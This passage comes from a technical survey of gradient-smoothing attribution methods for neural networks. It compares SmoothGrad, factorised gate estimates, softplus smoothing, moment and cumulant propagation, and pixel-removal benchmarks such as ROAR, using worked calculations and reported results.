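for a unit of variance 1 in layer $\ell$. At width 100, it grows from 0.31 in the second layer to 1.43 in the eighth. Both results are annealed, so they measure the variation between networks and not the error of the factorised estimate. They do show that a width sufficient for two layers may be too small for twenty.

Depth adds terms to the factorised estimate's telescoping sum and gates to each path, but skip connections reduce the effect on the error. If block $\ell$ has the Jacobian $I+\beta B_\ell$, with the factor $\beta$ from the analysis by Balduzzi and colleagues, multiplying the mean Jacobians of two blocks leaves out only $\beta^2\operatorname{Cov}(B_2,B_1)$. With $\beta=0.1$, that is a hundredth of the covariance between the two branches. The number of pairs grows from 120 for 16 blocks to 1,225 for 50, so many small terms can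 still add up if they have the same sign.

### Training

Cancellation relies on the output weights being independent of the other parameters, and training breaks this independence by adjusting the output weights to the features below them. Training also makes units in successive layers respond to related features. Suppose one unit on a path responds to a curved stroke, a later unit responds to a loop containing that stroke, and the path ends at the output for the digit 8. Noise that hides the stroke then tends to turn both units off together. This kind of positive dependence would make the factorised estimate too small on the paths that carry the evidence for the class. Trained networks probably behave this way, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

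Dependence between layers is stronger when the layers are narrow, because each unit then supplies a large share of the next layer's input. The two one-input networks are the extreme case, with only one unit per layer.

*Deterministic Variational Inference for Neural SDEs* (Look, Peters and Kandemir, 2020) tests part of the assumption that layers are independent. Its method predicts systems that evolve under random disturbances. The method needs the average Jacobian of a network, which it replaces with the product of the layers' average Jacobians. To justify this, the paper assumes that activations in different layers have almost no mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero for independent quantities. It tests this by feeding Gaussian noise into an apparently untrained network with two equally wide hidden layers. The average mutual information between units in different layers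 was already negligible by the paper's standard at 16 units per layer, and it fell sharply as the layers got wider.

The result supports the claim that width weakens the dependence between individual units, but it is only indirect evidence that the error in the gradient is small. Mutual information is roughly half the squared correlation for two fair gates, so a value as small as 0.001 corresponds to a correlation of 0.045. If a shared coin produced this correlation along a path of ten gates, the factorised estimate would be too small by a factor of 24. The assumption also covers only pairs of layers, which is not enough for a product of three or more, as the example of the three gates shows. This second problem does not arise in the test network, which has two hidden layers.

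### When plain sampling becomes more accurate

Let $V$ again be the variance of a single noisy gradient, $b$ the bias of the factorised estimate and $S$ its remaining sampling variance. The mean squared errors are $V/n$ for SmoothGrad with $n$ samples and $\lVert b\rVert^2+S$ for the factorised estimate. SmoothGrad is therefore more accurate once

$$n>\frac{V}{\lVert b\rVert^2+S}\approx\frac{V}{\lVert b\rVert^2},$$

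where the approximation applies if the expected gates come from enough noisy runs to make $S$ negligible.

For the first one-input network, a sampled gradient is 1 with probability 0.159 and otherwise 0, so $V=0.133$. The factorised estimate has a squared bias of 0.0063, so SmoothGrad is more accurate with 22 or more samples. For the second network, $V$ is 0.038 and the squared bias is 0.053, so even a single noisy gradient is more accurate than the factorised estimate with perfectly measured gates.

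The shared-coin model shows how strongly the crossover depends on the correlation. For a path of ten gates:

| Correlation between gates | True probability | Factorised value | SmoothGrad is more accurate beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | never |
| 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 5,917 samples |
| 0.01 | 0.0060 | 0.0010 | 238 samples |
| 0.1 | 0.051 | 0.0010 | 19 samples |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.0010 | 1 sample |

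The large savings calculated earlier for ten independent gates correspond to the first row. A correlation of 0.01 is enough to put SmoothGrad ahead at a few hundred samples.

For a whole heat map, if the spread of a single noisy gradient is $r_1$ times the length of the smoothed gradient and the bias is $q$ times that length, the crossover is at $(r_1/q)^2$ samples. With $r_1=10$, the crossover is at 400 samples for a bias of 50 per cent and at 10,000 for a bias of 10 per cent. With $r_1=1$, it is at 4 samples for a bias of 50 per cent and at 100 for a bias of 10 per cent.

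Squared error can mislead when sampling error exceeds the signal. With $r_1=10$ and 50 samples, SmoothGrad has a relative error of 1.4, so even a blank map, with a relative error of 1, would count as more accurate. Cosine similarity avoids this problem. If the factorised map has a similarity of $c$ to the true one, the earlier formula for SmoothGrad's similarity puts the crossover at

$$n=\frac{r_1^2\,c^2}{1-c^2}.$$

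For $r_1=10$, SmoothGrad would need about 430 samples to match a factorised map with a similarity of 0.9, and about 4,900 to match one with a similarity of 0.99. To match SmoothGrad with the 20 to 100 samples common in practice, the factorised map would need a similarity of only 0.41 to 0.71.

Near the crossover, it is better to combine the two than to choose. If their errors are independent, the weighted average with the smallest expected squared error gives the factorised estimate the weight

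$$\frac{V/n}{V/n+\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

At the crossover the weights are equal, and the average has half the squared error of either estimate. As $n$ grows, the weight on the factorised estimate shrinks to zero, so the combination still converges to the smoothed gradient.

### Measuring the bias in a trained network

These calculations all depend on $b$. A literature search found no direct measurement of $b$ in trained image classifiers, although it may have missed results in papers on other subjects. Good benchmark results, such as those of Hill and colleagues, cannot replace a direct measurement.

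The measurement would take little computation. Compute the factorised estimate $t$, then two SmoothGrad averages $\hat g_A$ and $\hat g_B$, using separate noise for all three. The dot product

$$(t-\hat g_A)\cdot(t-\hat g_B)$$

has the expected value $\lVert t-g_\sigma\rVert^2$ for the given $t$, because the errors of $\hat g_A$ and $\hat g_B$ are independent and average to zero. With well-measured gates, this is the squared bias. Simply measuring the distance between $t$ and a single SmoothGrad average would add the sampling error of that average to the result.

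The two averages can be quite noisy. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with $r_1=10$, averaging 25 samples leaves an error twice as long as the smoothed gradient. But if the errors are independent across pixels, the errors of the two averages are nearly perpendicular in so many dimensions, and the dot product differs from the squared bias by only about 1 per cent of the gradient's squared length. A bias of 20 per cent would be easy to detect, since its square is 4 per cent. Correlated errors would require more samples or an average over many images.

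## Replacing samples by formulas for each layer

The factorised estimate needs an expected gate for every ReLU unit, and SmoothDiff finds these numbers by counting how often each unit is active in noisy forward passes. A formula can replace the counting. If a unit's input is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, its expected gate is

$$P(\text{active})=\Phi(\mu/s).$$

This is exact in the first hidden layer, where $\mu=w^\top x+b$ and $s=\sigma\lVert w\rVert$. In later layers, the inputs are no longer exactly Gaussian, and $\mu$ and $s$ depend on all the earlier layers. The simplest methods use the same $s$ for every unit. Moment propagation instead calculates $\mu$ and $s$ for each unit from the previous layer.

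### Softplus in place of ReLU

Softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU,

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\ln\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right),$$

and its derivative $1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$ rises gradually from 0 to 1, more gently for smaller $\beta$. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, propose $\beta$-smoothing, which replaces every ReLU with softplus and takes the ordinary gradient of the new network. This needs only one forward and one backward pass.

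For a single unit, they prove that $\beta$-smoothing equals SmoothGrad with infinitely many samples. The noise in this theorem is not Gaussian but logistic, with density

$$p_\beta(\varepsilon)=\frac{\beta}{\left(e^{\beta\varepsilon/2}+e^{-\beta\varepsilon/2}\right)^2}$$

and a standard deviation of about $1.8/\beta$. The proof averages a ReLU over unknown noise, requires the result to be softplus, and differentiates twice. The second derivative of softplus is then the density of the noise. For a unit with weight vector $w$, the noise reaches the unit multiplied by $\lVert w\rVert$, so the matching softplus has the parameter $\beta/\lVert w\rVert$.

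The extension to several pixels is approximate. The proof uses independent logistic noise for each pixel and treats the weighted sum of that noise as logistic too, but only Gaussian noise keeps its distribution when summed this way. The error is small because a sum over many pixels is nearly Gaussian, and the Gaussian and logistic cumulative distribution functions with the same standard deviation differ by at most about 0.02.

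Depth matters more, because each unit in a deep softplus network passes on the average output it would have if independent noise of the same strength reached every unit. Real input noise is instead shared between layers and varies in strength from unit to unit. Dombrowski and colleagues stress that the theorem covers only one layer, but report that the maps from both methods look similar in deeper networks.

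Their main experiment tested how well smoothing protects explanations against manipulation. They altered 100 ImageNet photographs almost invisibly, so that a VGG-16 network kept its classification but the attribution map matched that of an unrelated image. Lowering $\beta$ restored the original map. When they attacked the smoothed maps directly, $\beta$-smoothing and SmoothGrad were about equally robust, and both were far more robust than the plain gradient. This shows that softplus can provide similar stability with much less computation, though the two maps may still differ.

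### Soft gates in the backward pass only

In SoftPullback, Satkiewicz and colleagues soften the gates only in the backward pass, using one temperature for all ReLU units. They derive the soft gate for ReLU layers that follow batch normalisation, which puts the inputs of different units on a comparable scale across the training data. But these inputs can still differ in how strongly they respond to noise on a single image.

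The wider family of methods, called Semantic Pullbacks, replaces the gradient with a pullback, which is the product of the layers' matrices without the derivatives of gates or attention weights. It does this in four procedures: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, FusionGrad and gradient ascent. Across these four procedures, three networks and five measures, there are 60 comparisons. Judged by 95 per cent confidence intervals, the pullback version was better in 46 and worse in 7, and the other 7 were inconclusive.

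The improvement depends strongly on the measure. Pullbacks won all 24 comparisons on infidelity and Focus and 11 of 12 on sensitivity, but only 11 of 24 on the two measures that correlate attributions with changes in the score. They also won more often on the two convolutional networks (33 of 40 comparisons) than on the transformer PVT (13 of 20), whose gates the method does not soften.

The ascent version, PullbackAscent, takes five steps in image space along the normalised SoftPullback map, recomputes the map after each step and uses the total displacement as the explanation. On ResNet-50, its infidelity was 5.4, compared with 6.0 for a single SoftPullback map and 29.5 for gradient ascent. PullbackAscent no longer estimates a smoothed gradient at the input, because each step moves further from the input. Satkiewicz and colleagues also tried logistic gates instead of normal ones and got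 similar maps, which suggests the exact shape of the gate matters little.

### Propagating means and variances

Moment propagation calculates how strongly the noise affects each unit by updating means and variances at every layer. It starts with the pixel values as means and $\sigma^2$ as the variance of every pixel. A linear step with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns the means $m$ into $Wm+b$. If the incoming values are uncorrelated and have variances $v_i$, the new variance of unit $j$ is $\sum_i W_{ji}^2 v_i$.

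For a ReLU unit whose input is Gaussian, the average output is

$$M(\mu,s)=\mu\,\Phi(\mu/s)+s\,\varphi(\mu/s),$$

and the variance of the output is

$$(\mu^2+s^2)\,\Phi(\mu/s)+\mu s\,\varphi(\mu/s)-M(\mu,s)^2.$$

*Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* (Gast and Roth, 2018) prints the variance formula with $\mu$ in place of $\mu^2$. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory, 2026) gives the correct version.

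At the last layer, the method yields an estimate of the average score, which is the smoothed function $f_\sigma(x)$. Differentiating this estimate with respect to the pixels by ordinary backpropagation gives an estimate of the smoothed gradient. The derivatives of $M$ with respect to $\mu$ and $s$ are simply $\Phi(\mu/s)$ and $\varphi(\mu/s)$, so for pixel $i$

$$\partial_iM=\Phi(\mu/s)\,\partial_i\mu+\varphi(\mu/s)\,\partial_is.$$

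The first term multiplies by the expected gate, as the factorised estimate does. The second term describes how the pixel changes the spread of the unit's input and stands in for the covariance that the factorised estimate leaves out.

To see why, let $U$ be the unit's noisy input, $G$ its gate and $U_i$ the derivative of $U$ with respect to pixel $i$. The exact derivative of the unit's average output is

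$$\mathbb{E}[G\,U_i]=\mathbb{E}[G]\,\mathbb{E}[U_i]+\operatorname{Cov}(G,U_i).$$

If brightening the pixel widens the spread of $U$, then $U_i$ tends to be large when $U$ is large, which is also when the gate tends to be open. Differentiating the variance of $U$ gives $\operatorname{Cov}(U,U_i)=s\,\partial_is$. If $U$ and $U_i$ are jointly Gaussian, the covariance between $U_i$ and the gate is exactly $\varphi(\mu/s)\,\partial_is$. For other distributions, the formula recovers only part of this covariance.

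This also explains what moment propagation adds in wide networks. With two hidden layers, let $u_i$ be the weight from a pixel to first-layer unit $i$, $p_i$ that unit's expected gate and $m_i$ its average output. If we ignore covariances between first-layer units, the spread terms contribute

$$\sum_jv_j\,\frac{\varphi(\mu_j/s_j)}{s_j}\sum_iW_{ji}^2\,m_i(1-p_i)\,u_i$$

to the derivative. These are the same squared weights $W_{ji}^2$ that make up the main part of the factorised estimate's bias in wide random networks. Even a method that propagates only variances therefore includes a correction for that bias.

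### The two one-input networks again

For $\text{ReLU}(0.1-\text{ReLU}(x))$ at $x=0$ with $\sigma=1$, the first unit has $\mu=0$ and $s=1$. Its output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, so the second unit's input has mean $0.1-0.399=-0.299$ and standard deviation 0.584. Increasing $x$ changes this mean at the rate −0.5 and the standard deviation at the rate 0.342. With $\mu/s=-0.512$, the estimate is

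$$0.304\times(-0.5)+0.350\times0.342=-0.033.$$

The true value is −0.040, and the factorised estimate gives −0.27. The table adds the other network from the previous section and softplus with $\beta=1.74$, the value that Dombrowski and colleagues match to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1:

| Function | True smoothed gradient | Factorised | Softplus | Moment propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
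| $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x)-1)$ | 0.159 | 0.079 | 0.130 | 0.156 |
| $\text{ReLU}(0.1-\text{ReLU}(x))$ | −0.040 | −0.270 | −0.187 | −0.033 |
| Sum | 0.119 | −0.191 | −0.056 | 0.123 |

Moment propagation is the only approximation here that gives the sum the correct sign. For the chain of ten ReLUs, where all gates open together, it gives 0.52, close to the true value of 0.5, while the factorised estimate is 0.001.

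Some of this accuracy is luck, because two errors nearly cancel in the second network. The true expected gate of the second unit is 0.540, but the Gaussian formula gives 0.304 because the output of a ReLU is zero half the time and so is far from Gaussian. This shifts the first term by 0.118. The spread term is 0.120 instead of the true covariance of 0.230, an error of 0.110 in the opposite direction. *A Complete Characterisation of ReLU-Invariant Distributions* (2021) makes the general point that ReLU layers do not preserve Gaussian distributions, so the formulas are not guaranteed to be accurate after several layers.

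### Variances only

Gast and Roth estimate the uncertainty of a network's prediction by propagating one mean and one variance per unit, treating all units in a layer as independent. They use assumed density filtering, which replaces the true distribution after each layer with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. The method works on existing architectures with small changes. For max pooling, it repeatedly applies the known formulas for the larger of two Gaussian values across the window.

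Propagation takes about twice the computation of an ordinary forward pass. If the backward pass doubles as well, a smoothed gradient takes about as long as four ordinary passes, compared with 100 for SmoothGrad with 50 samples.

The weakness is the assumption that units in the same layer are independent. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a network that copies one standard normal input into $m$ hidden units and averages them. The average equals the input and has variance 1, but a method that treats the copies as independent calculates a variance of $1/m$. With 100 copies, it underestimates the standard deviation by a factor of ten. If the next layer adds 0.1 and applies a ReLU, the correct expected gate at $x=0$ is 0.54, but the method gives 0.84.

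In convolutional networks, neighbouring units share many input pixels, so such correlations are likely. They don't affect the average score in a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, because that average depends only on the mean output of each unit. With more layers, they change the spread of the inputs to later units.

### Full covariances

Including these correlations requires propagating the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of each layer. A linear step turns it into $W\Sigma W^\top$. The ReLU step is harder, because the covariance of two ReLU outputs depends on the means, variances and correlation of their inputs.

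Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, solve it with a series. For two Gaussian inputs with covariance $\Sigma_{ij}$ and average outputs $M_i$ and $M_j$,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(a_i,a_j)=\sum_{k=1}^\infty\frac{\Sigma_{ij}^k}{k!}\,\frac{\partial^kM_i}{\partial\mu_i^k}\,\frac{\partial^kM_j}{\partial\mu_j^k}.$$

For ReLU units, the first term is $\Sigma_{ij}$ times the two expected gates. The second is $\frac12\Sigma_{ij}^2$ times the product of $\varphi(\mu_i/s_i)/s_i$ and $\varphi(\mu_j/s_j)/s_j$. If both inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the exact covariance of the outputs is 0.1453. The first term alone gives 0.1250, and the first two together give 0.1449. The series also works for GELU and for step functions.

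Kuang and Lin replace the series with exact formulas for ReLU, GELU, step and sine activations. Thompson and McCrory also derive an exact formula for ReLU, and check it on a network with 12 hidden units that predicts the condition of lithium-ion batteries. The difference between the formula's result and the sampled estimate shrank as $1/\sqrt n$, as expected if the formula is correct and the only error is sampling noise.

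Kuang and Lin also cover skip connections, which require the covariance between a unit's output and the value that bypasses it. For Gaussian inputs, this is the covariance before the ReLU times the expected gate. Max pooling fits the same framework because, as Wright and colleagues point out, it can be rewritten as linear and ReLU steps using $\max(a,b)=a+\text{ReLU}(b-a)$. Attention does not fit, since Kuang and Lin know of no exact formulas for softmax.

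They compared exact moment matching with simpler approximations on 36 kinds of random network at three noise levels. They measured error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a distance between distributions) from a Gaussian with the correct mean and covariance. At the highest noise level, linearising the network gave a median error about 340 times that of exact moment matching. In separate tests on Bayesian networks with one hidden layer, the series became more accurate with each added term, but the exact formulas were still more accurate.

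They also prove that the error shrinks as $\sigma^4$ for small noise, compared with $\sigma^2$ for linearisation. The theorem requires activations with four bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU, and it covers the distribution of the outputs but not their gradients.

Even with exact covariances, the formulas still rely on the Gaussian assumption. Kuang and Lin construct a network whose hidden value is either 0 or 2 with equal probability. Its output is $\alpha$ if this value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so it is always 0. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance exceeds 3 with probability 0.023, so the propagated mean is $0.023\,\alpha$, and its derivative with respect to the input is $0.043\,\alpha$ instead of 0. The error grows without limit as $\alpha$ increases. Steep ramps made of ReLU units can approximate the step functions in this network.

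### The cost of each version

For a layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, the leading costs are:

| Method | Numbers stored per layer | Multiplications per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread for every unit | $n$ | $n^2$ |
| Means and variances | $2n$ | $2n^2$ |
| Means and full covariances | $n^2$ | $2n^3$ |
| Sampling with $N$ forward passes | $n$ | $Nn^2$ |

Propagating full covariances through a network of width $n$ takes about as much computation as $2n$ forward passes, or 512 at width 256. The ReLU step adds only about $kn^2$ operations for $k$ terms of the series.

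Memory is the bigger obstacle for image classifiers. The first ReLU layer of ResNet-50 has 802,816 units for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so its covariance matrix would have about 640 billion entries and take up 2.6 terabytes at four bytes each. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) uses propagated moments to find the pixels that determine a classification. It saves memory by writing the covariance as $QQ^\top$ with a narrow matrix $Q$ and propagating only $Q$.

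With 50 columns, $Q$ would need about 160 megabytes for the same layer, and each linear step would take as much computation as 50 forward passes. A smoothed gradient uses independent noise on every pixel, which has no dominant directions, so 50 columns can hold only 6 per cent of the noise variance for 784 pixels. The calculated spreads would therefore be too small unless one added back the missing variance separately.

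### Shapley values by moment propagation

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, use moment propagation for a different attribution. The Shapley value of a feature is its average effect on the output when one adds it to a random subset of the other features and sets the rest to a baseline such as zero. For $N$ features it is

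$$R_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\mathbb{E}_{|S|=k}\big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x_S)\big],$$

where $S$ is a random subset of size $k$ that excludes feature $i$. An exact calculation needs $2^N$ network evaluations.

Their method, DASP, replaces the random subsets with a distribution. A first-layer unit adds up the weighted values of $k$ randomly chosen features, and for large subsets this sum is roughly Gaussian. DASP calculates the sum's mean and variance and propagates them through the remaining layers with Gast and Roth's variances-only method to get the average output. For each of several subset sizes, it does this with and without feature $i$, then averages the differences across sizes. With ten subset sizes, an image of 784 pixels needs 15,680 propagations.

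Ancona and colleagues tested DASP on three trained networks. One estimated the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, few enough to calculate the exact values with 262,144 evaluations per patient. The other two classified DNA sequences and handwritten digits. For these, the reference values came from very long sampling runs. In all three tests, DASP was closer to the reference values than fast approximations such as Integrated Gradients, and sampling methods needed far more evaluations to match it. With enough evaluations, sampling became more accurate than DASP, because DASP has a bias that more computation does not remove.

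In these results, the Gaussian approximation was useful in trained networks, not only random ones. The evidence for smoothed gradients is indirect, because DASP subtracts two propagated outputs instead of differentiating one. A smoothed gradient would need much less computation than DASP, since a single backward pass gives the derivatives for all pixels.

### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center extend moment propagation beyond means and covariances by tracking cumulants, a series of quantities that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and all higher-order ones are zero for a Gaussian. The higher-order cumulants therefore measure the departures from a Gaussian that moment matching leaves out.

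The task is to estimate the average output of a fully connected network with random weights when the inputs are independent standard normal values. In the notation of smoothed gradients, this is the smoothed function at the input $x=0$ with noise level 1. The network has $L$ hidden layers of width $n$ and no biases, and the weights have variance $2/n$. The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and runs no samples through it:

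1. Choose the highest order $K$ of cumulants to track. Start with means of 0, variances of 1 and all other cumulants equal to 0.
2. At each linear step, multiply every cumulant by the weight matrix once for each of its indices. Means become $W\mu$, covariances become $W\Sigma W^\top$, and third-order cumulants, which form an $n\times n\times n$ array, take three multiplications.
3. At each activation step, expand the activation function in Hermite polynomials, which are suited to averages over Gaussian values. Then calculate the cumulants of the outputs from those of the inputs.
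4. After the last layer, return the means.

The coefficients in step 3 are the average derivatives of the activation function. For a ReLU, they begin with the average output $h_0=M$, the expected gate $h_1=\Phi(\mu/s)$ and $h_2=\varphi(\mu/s)/s$. The formula for the new cumulants is a sum over diagrams, each of which describes one way to connect the units through the cumulants of their inputs. For two units with Gaussian inputs, the sum reduces to the series of Wright and colleagues. For three different units $i$, $j$ and $k$, the largest terms have the form

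$$h_2^{(i)}\,h_1^{(j)}\,h_1^{(k)}\,\Sigma_{ij}\,\Sigma_{ik},$$

with one such term for each choice of the unit that appears in both covariances. These terms show how a ReLU layer turns ordinary correlations into a non-Gaussian distribution. The coefficient $h_2$ reflects the kink of the ReLU, and it would be zero for a linear activation.

With $K=1$, the algorithm tracks the means and a single average variance. With $K=2$, it tracks the full covariance matrix, calculates the variances of the ReLU outputs exactly, and approximates the covariances between different units by the first term of the series. Wu and colleagues argue that exact covariances, such as those of Kuang and Lin, would hardly help in wide random networks. Covariances between different units are about $1/\sqrt n$ there, so the second term of the series is about $\sqrt n$ times smaller than the first.

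An augmented variant also tracks parts of the next order, which makes the result more accurate but takes more computation. A factorised variant, which is unrelated to the factorised estimate of the gradient, stores the cumulants in compressed form when $K$ is 3 or more. It gives the same result with about $n$ times less computation, ignoring constants and the effect of depth.

### Theorems and the effect of depth

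Sampling needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ forward passes to reach a mean squared error of $\epsilon^2$. For a network of width $n$ with a fixed number of layers, these passes take $n^2/\epsilon^2$ operations. Wu and colleagues prove that the basic algorithm takes time of the same order. If $\epsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$, the factorised version takes $n/\epsilon^2$ operations, so it is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to $n$.

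The theorems hold on average over random weights, for a fixed depth, as the width tends to infinity. They assume polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, but the measured errors for ReLU networks varied with width as predicted.

The number of layers has a large effect. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, divided by the variance of a single forward pass, is at most about

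$$c_K\left(\frac Ln\right)^K,$$

where $c_K$ depends only on $K$. With $N$ samples, the same quantity is $1/N$. Ignoring the constant, covariance propagation at width 256 should be as accurate as about 16,000 samples with two hidden layers, 4,100 with four and 1,000 with eight. Its own computation per layer stays the same, equivalent to at least several hundred samples, so most of the advantage has gone at eight layers.

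Raising $K$ does not solve this. At width 256, each further order in the basic version takes about 256 times as much computation. With eight layers, each order divides the error by only 32, whereas sampling with 256 times as many passes would divide it by 256.

### Results at width 256

Wu and colleagues compared the algorithm with sampling on random ReLU networks, using five sets of weights and about 17 billion samples to determine the correct averages. At an equal number of arithmetic operations, the factorised versions had these advantages at width 256:

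| Hidden layers | Mean squared error compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Higher than sampling once $K$ reaches 4 |

Quasi-Monte Carlo reduced sampling error by a factor of only 1 to 10. Networks with GELU and tanh activations gave similar results to ReLU networks. The algorithm did poorly in narrow networks, where a higher $K$ sometimes made it worse.

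The advantage is smaller in actual running time. The current code spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which run slowly in Python. It still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but its relative performance was generally worse than expected from the operation counts.

Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a step function that is 1 when its input exceeds 3, and estimated its average, which is the expected gate of a ReLU unit with a bias of −3. With $K=3$ and about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the relative error stayed below 30 per cent for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/5,695. At such probabilities, 5,695 samples usually include no active case. Fitting a Gaussian to the unit's input was less accurate for these rare events because it leaves out the third and higher cumulants. Propagating only means and covariances is therefore likely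 to give inaccurate estimates for gates that rarely open.

### An error that stops falling with width

The series for covariances is accurate when the covariance between two units is small, but a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider. For a ReLU unit with a standard normal input, the first term of the series gives an output variance of 0.25, while the correct value is 0.341. Using only this term for variances would therefore lose about a quarter of the variance at every layer.

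The algorithm avoids this error by treating repeated indices separately. It expands powers of the activation function, such as its square, and uses those expansions to calculate variances and similar quantities. For odd $K$, it also tracks one more number, which summarizes the most important cumulants of the next order. For $K=1$, this number is the total variance of the layer.

Wu and colleagues removed both adjustments to test whether they matter. In networks with four hidden layers, the mean squared error of the full algorithm fell as $1/n^K$, while the reduced version's error levelled off as the width grew, so the reduced version was no longer competitive with sampling. Tracking more cumulants is therefore not enough if the formulas for individual units are inaccurate.

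### The distillation test

Every step of the algorithm is differentiable, so its estimate can serve as a training loss. Wu and colleagues tested this with distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. The teacher had random weights and width 16, the student had width 8, and both had four hidden layers. The loss was the average squared difference between matching outputs of the two networks. This equals the squared difference between the two mean outputs, plus both variances, minus twice the covariance, so computing it requires only means and covariances.

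To get the covariance between the two networks, they stacked both into one larger network and gave both halves the same input. They then trained the student for 256 steps with $K=2$ and compared this with ordinary training on batches of 36 random inputs, which takes a similar amount of computation per step.

The student learned well from the propagated loss, but slightly less efficiently than from samples. Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, their guarantees cover random weights, and training makes the student's weights less random. Second, the propagated loss has no sampling error but does have a bias, which can push the weights in the same direction at each training step, whereas sampling errors partly cancel over many steps.

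### From average outputs to smoothed gradients

Wu and colleagues estimated average outputs of random networks and did not compute smoothed gradients. Their method could presumably compute them, since it is differentiable. One would start with the pixel values $x$ as means and $\sigma^2$ as the variances, propagate the cumulants to the class score, and backpropagate through the whole calculation to $x$. The distillation test shows that such derivatives can be useful, but those derivatives were with respect to the weights of very small networks, and their accuracy was not measured.

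An accurate output does not guarantee an accurate gradient. If an estimate of the smoothed function is off by $0.01\sin(100x)$, its error never exceeds 0.01, but the error of its derivative reaches 1. The gradient can also be accurate when the output is not. For $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x)-1)$ at $x=0$, moment propagation gives an average output of 0.046 instead of 0.083, an error of 45 per cent, while its gradient is off by less than 2 per cent. The reported errors of average outputs therefore do not predict the errors of the corresponding heat maps.

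Trained image classifiers are also much harder to handle than the networks in these experiments. They are often deeper, their weights are not random, and their convolutional layers have far too many units for full covariance matrices. Wu and colleagues describe trained networks as a key open challenge and propose separating the structured part of the weights from the random part.

For attribution, the accuracy of a propagated gradient is easy to measure one network at a time. The dot-product test for the factorised estimate works equally well with this gradient as $t$, even if the Gaussian assumption fails.

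## Whether a more accurate smoothed gradient explains the network better

The dot-product test measures how close an estimate is to the smoothed gradient $g_\sigma(x)$. It does not measure whether the smoothed gradient describes the original network, or whether the resulting map helps a person or scores well on a benchmark. A method can do well by one of these criteria and badly by the others.

For SmoothGrad with $n$ samples, the squared distance between the estimate $\hat g$ and the network's own gradient at the input has two parts:

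$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat g-\nabla f(x)\rVert^2=\frac Vn+\lVert g_\sigma(x)-\nabla f(x)\rVert^2 .$$

More samples shrink only the sampling error $V/n$. For the single ReLU unit at $x=1$ with $\sigma=1$ and 50 samples, the sampling error is 0.003 and the other part is 0.025, so even unlimited sampling would remove only about a tenth of the total. The rest is the squared bias of the plain gradient as an estimate of the smoothed one. Someone who wants to explain the network at exactly $x$ would count this same quantity as the error of the smoothed gradient.

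### Removing pixels

A common way to test a map is to remove the pixels it ranks highest and measure how quickly the class score or the accuracy falls, but the network was not trained on images with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. After they retrained the network on images altered in the same way, it reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information. A removed patch can also influence the network through its shape and position, as Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) point out in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*.

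Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR). They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train five new networks on the altered images. The lower the accuracy of the new networks, the better the map. In a check on artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16, they removed features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the worst ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed constant until they began removing the informative features.

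However, the new networks can use different pixels from the original one. If two pixels carry the same information and the original network uses only one, removing that pixel does not lower the new network's accuracy, because it can learn to use the other. ROAR therefore measures where the data contain information about the class, and only indirectly what the original network relies on.

### The retraining benchmark of 2018

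Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to ResNet-50 classifiers. The averaged methods used 15 noisy copies of each image. They also ran the reverse test, which keeps only the highest-ranked pixels, so a good map gives high accuracy. With no pixels removed, accuracy was 84.5 per cent on Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and 66.7 per cent on Birdsnap (photographs of birds).

| Ranking | Food-101, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Food-101, only top 10% kept |
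|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.4 | 38.1 | 68.1 |
| Plain gradient | 78.4 | 56.1 | 78.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.1 | 65.0 | 83.3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.3 | 12.4 | 73.1 |
| VarGrad | 15.7 | 9.2 | 74.2 |

In the removal test, SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient, which did worse than a random ranking. The squared and variance versions did far better than all three. In the reverse test, SmoothGrad did best. Hooker and colleagues give the reverse test less weight because it separates the methods less clearly.

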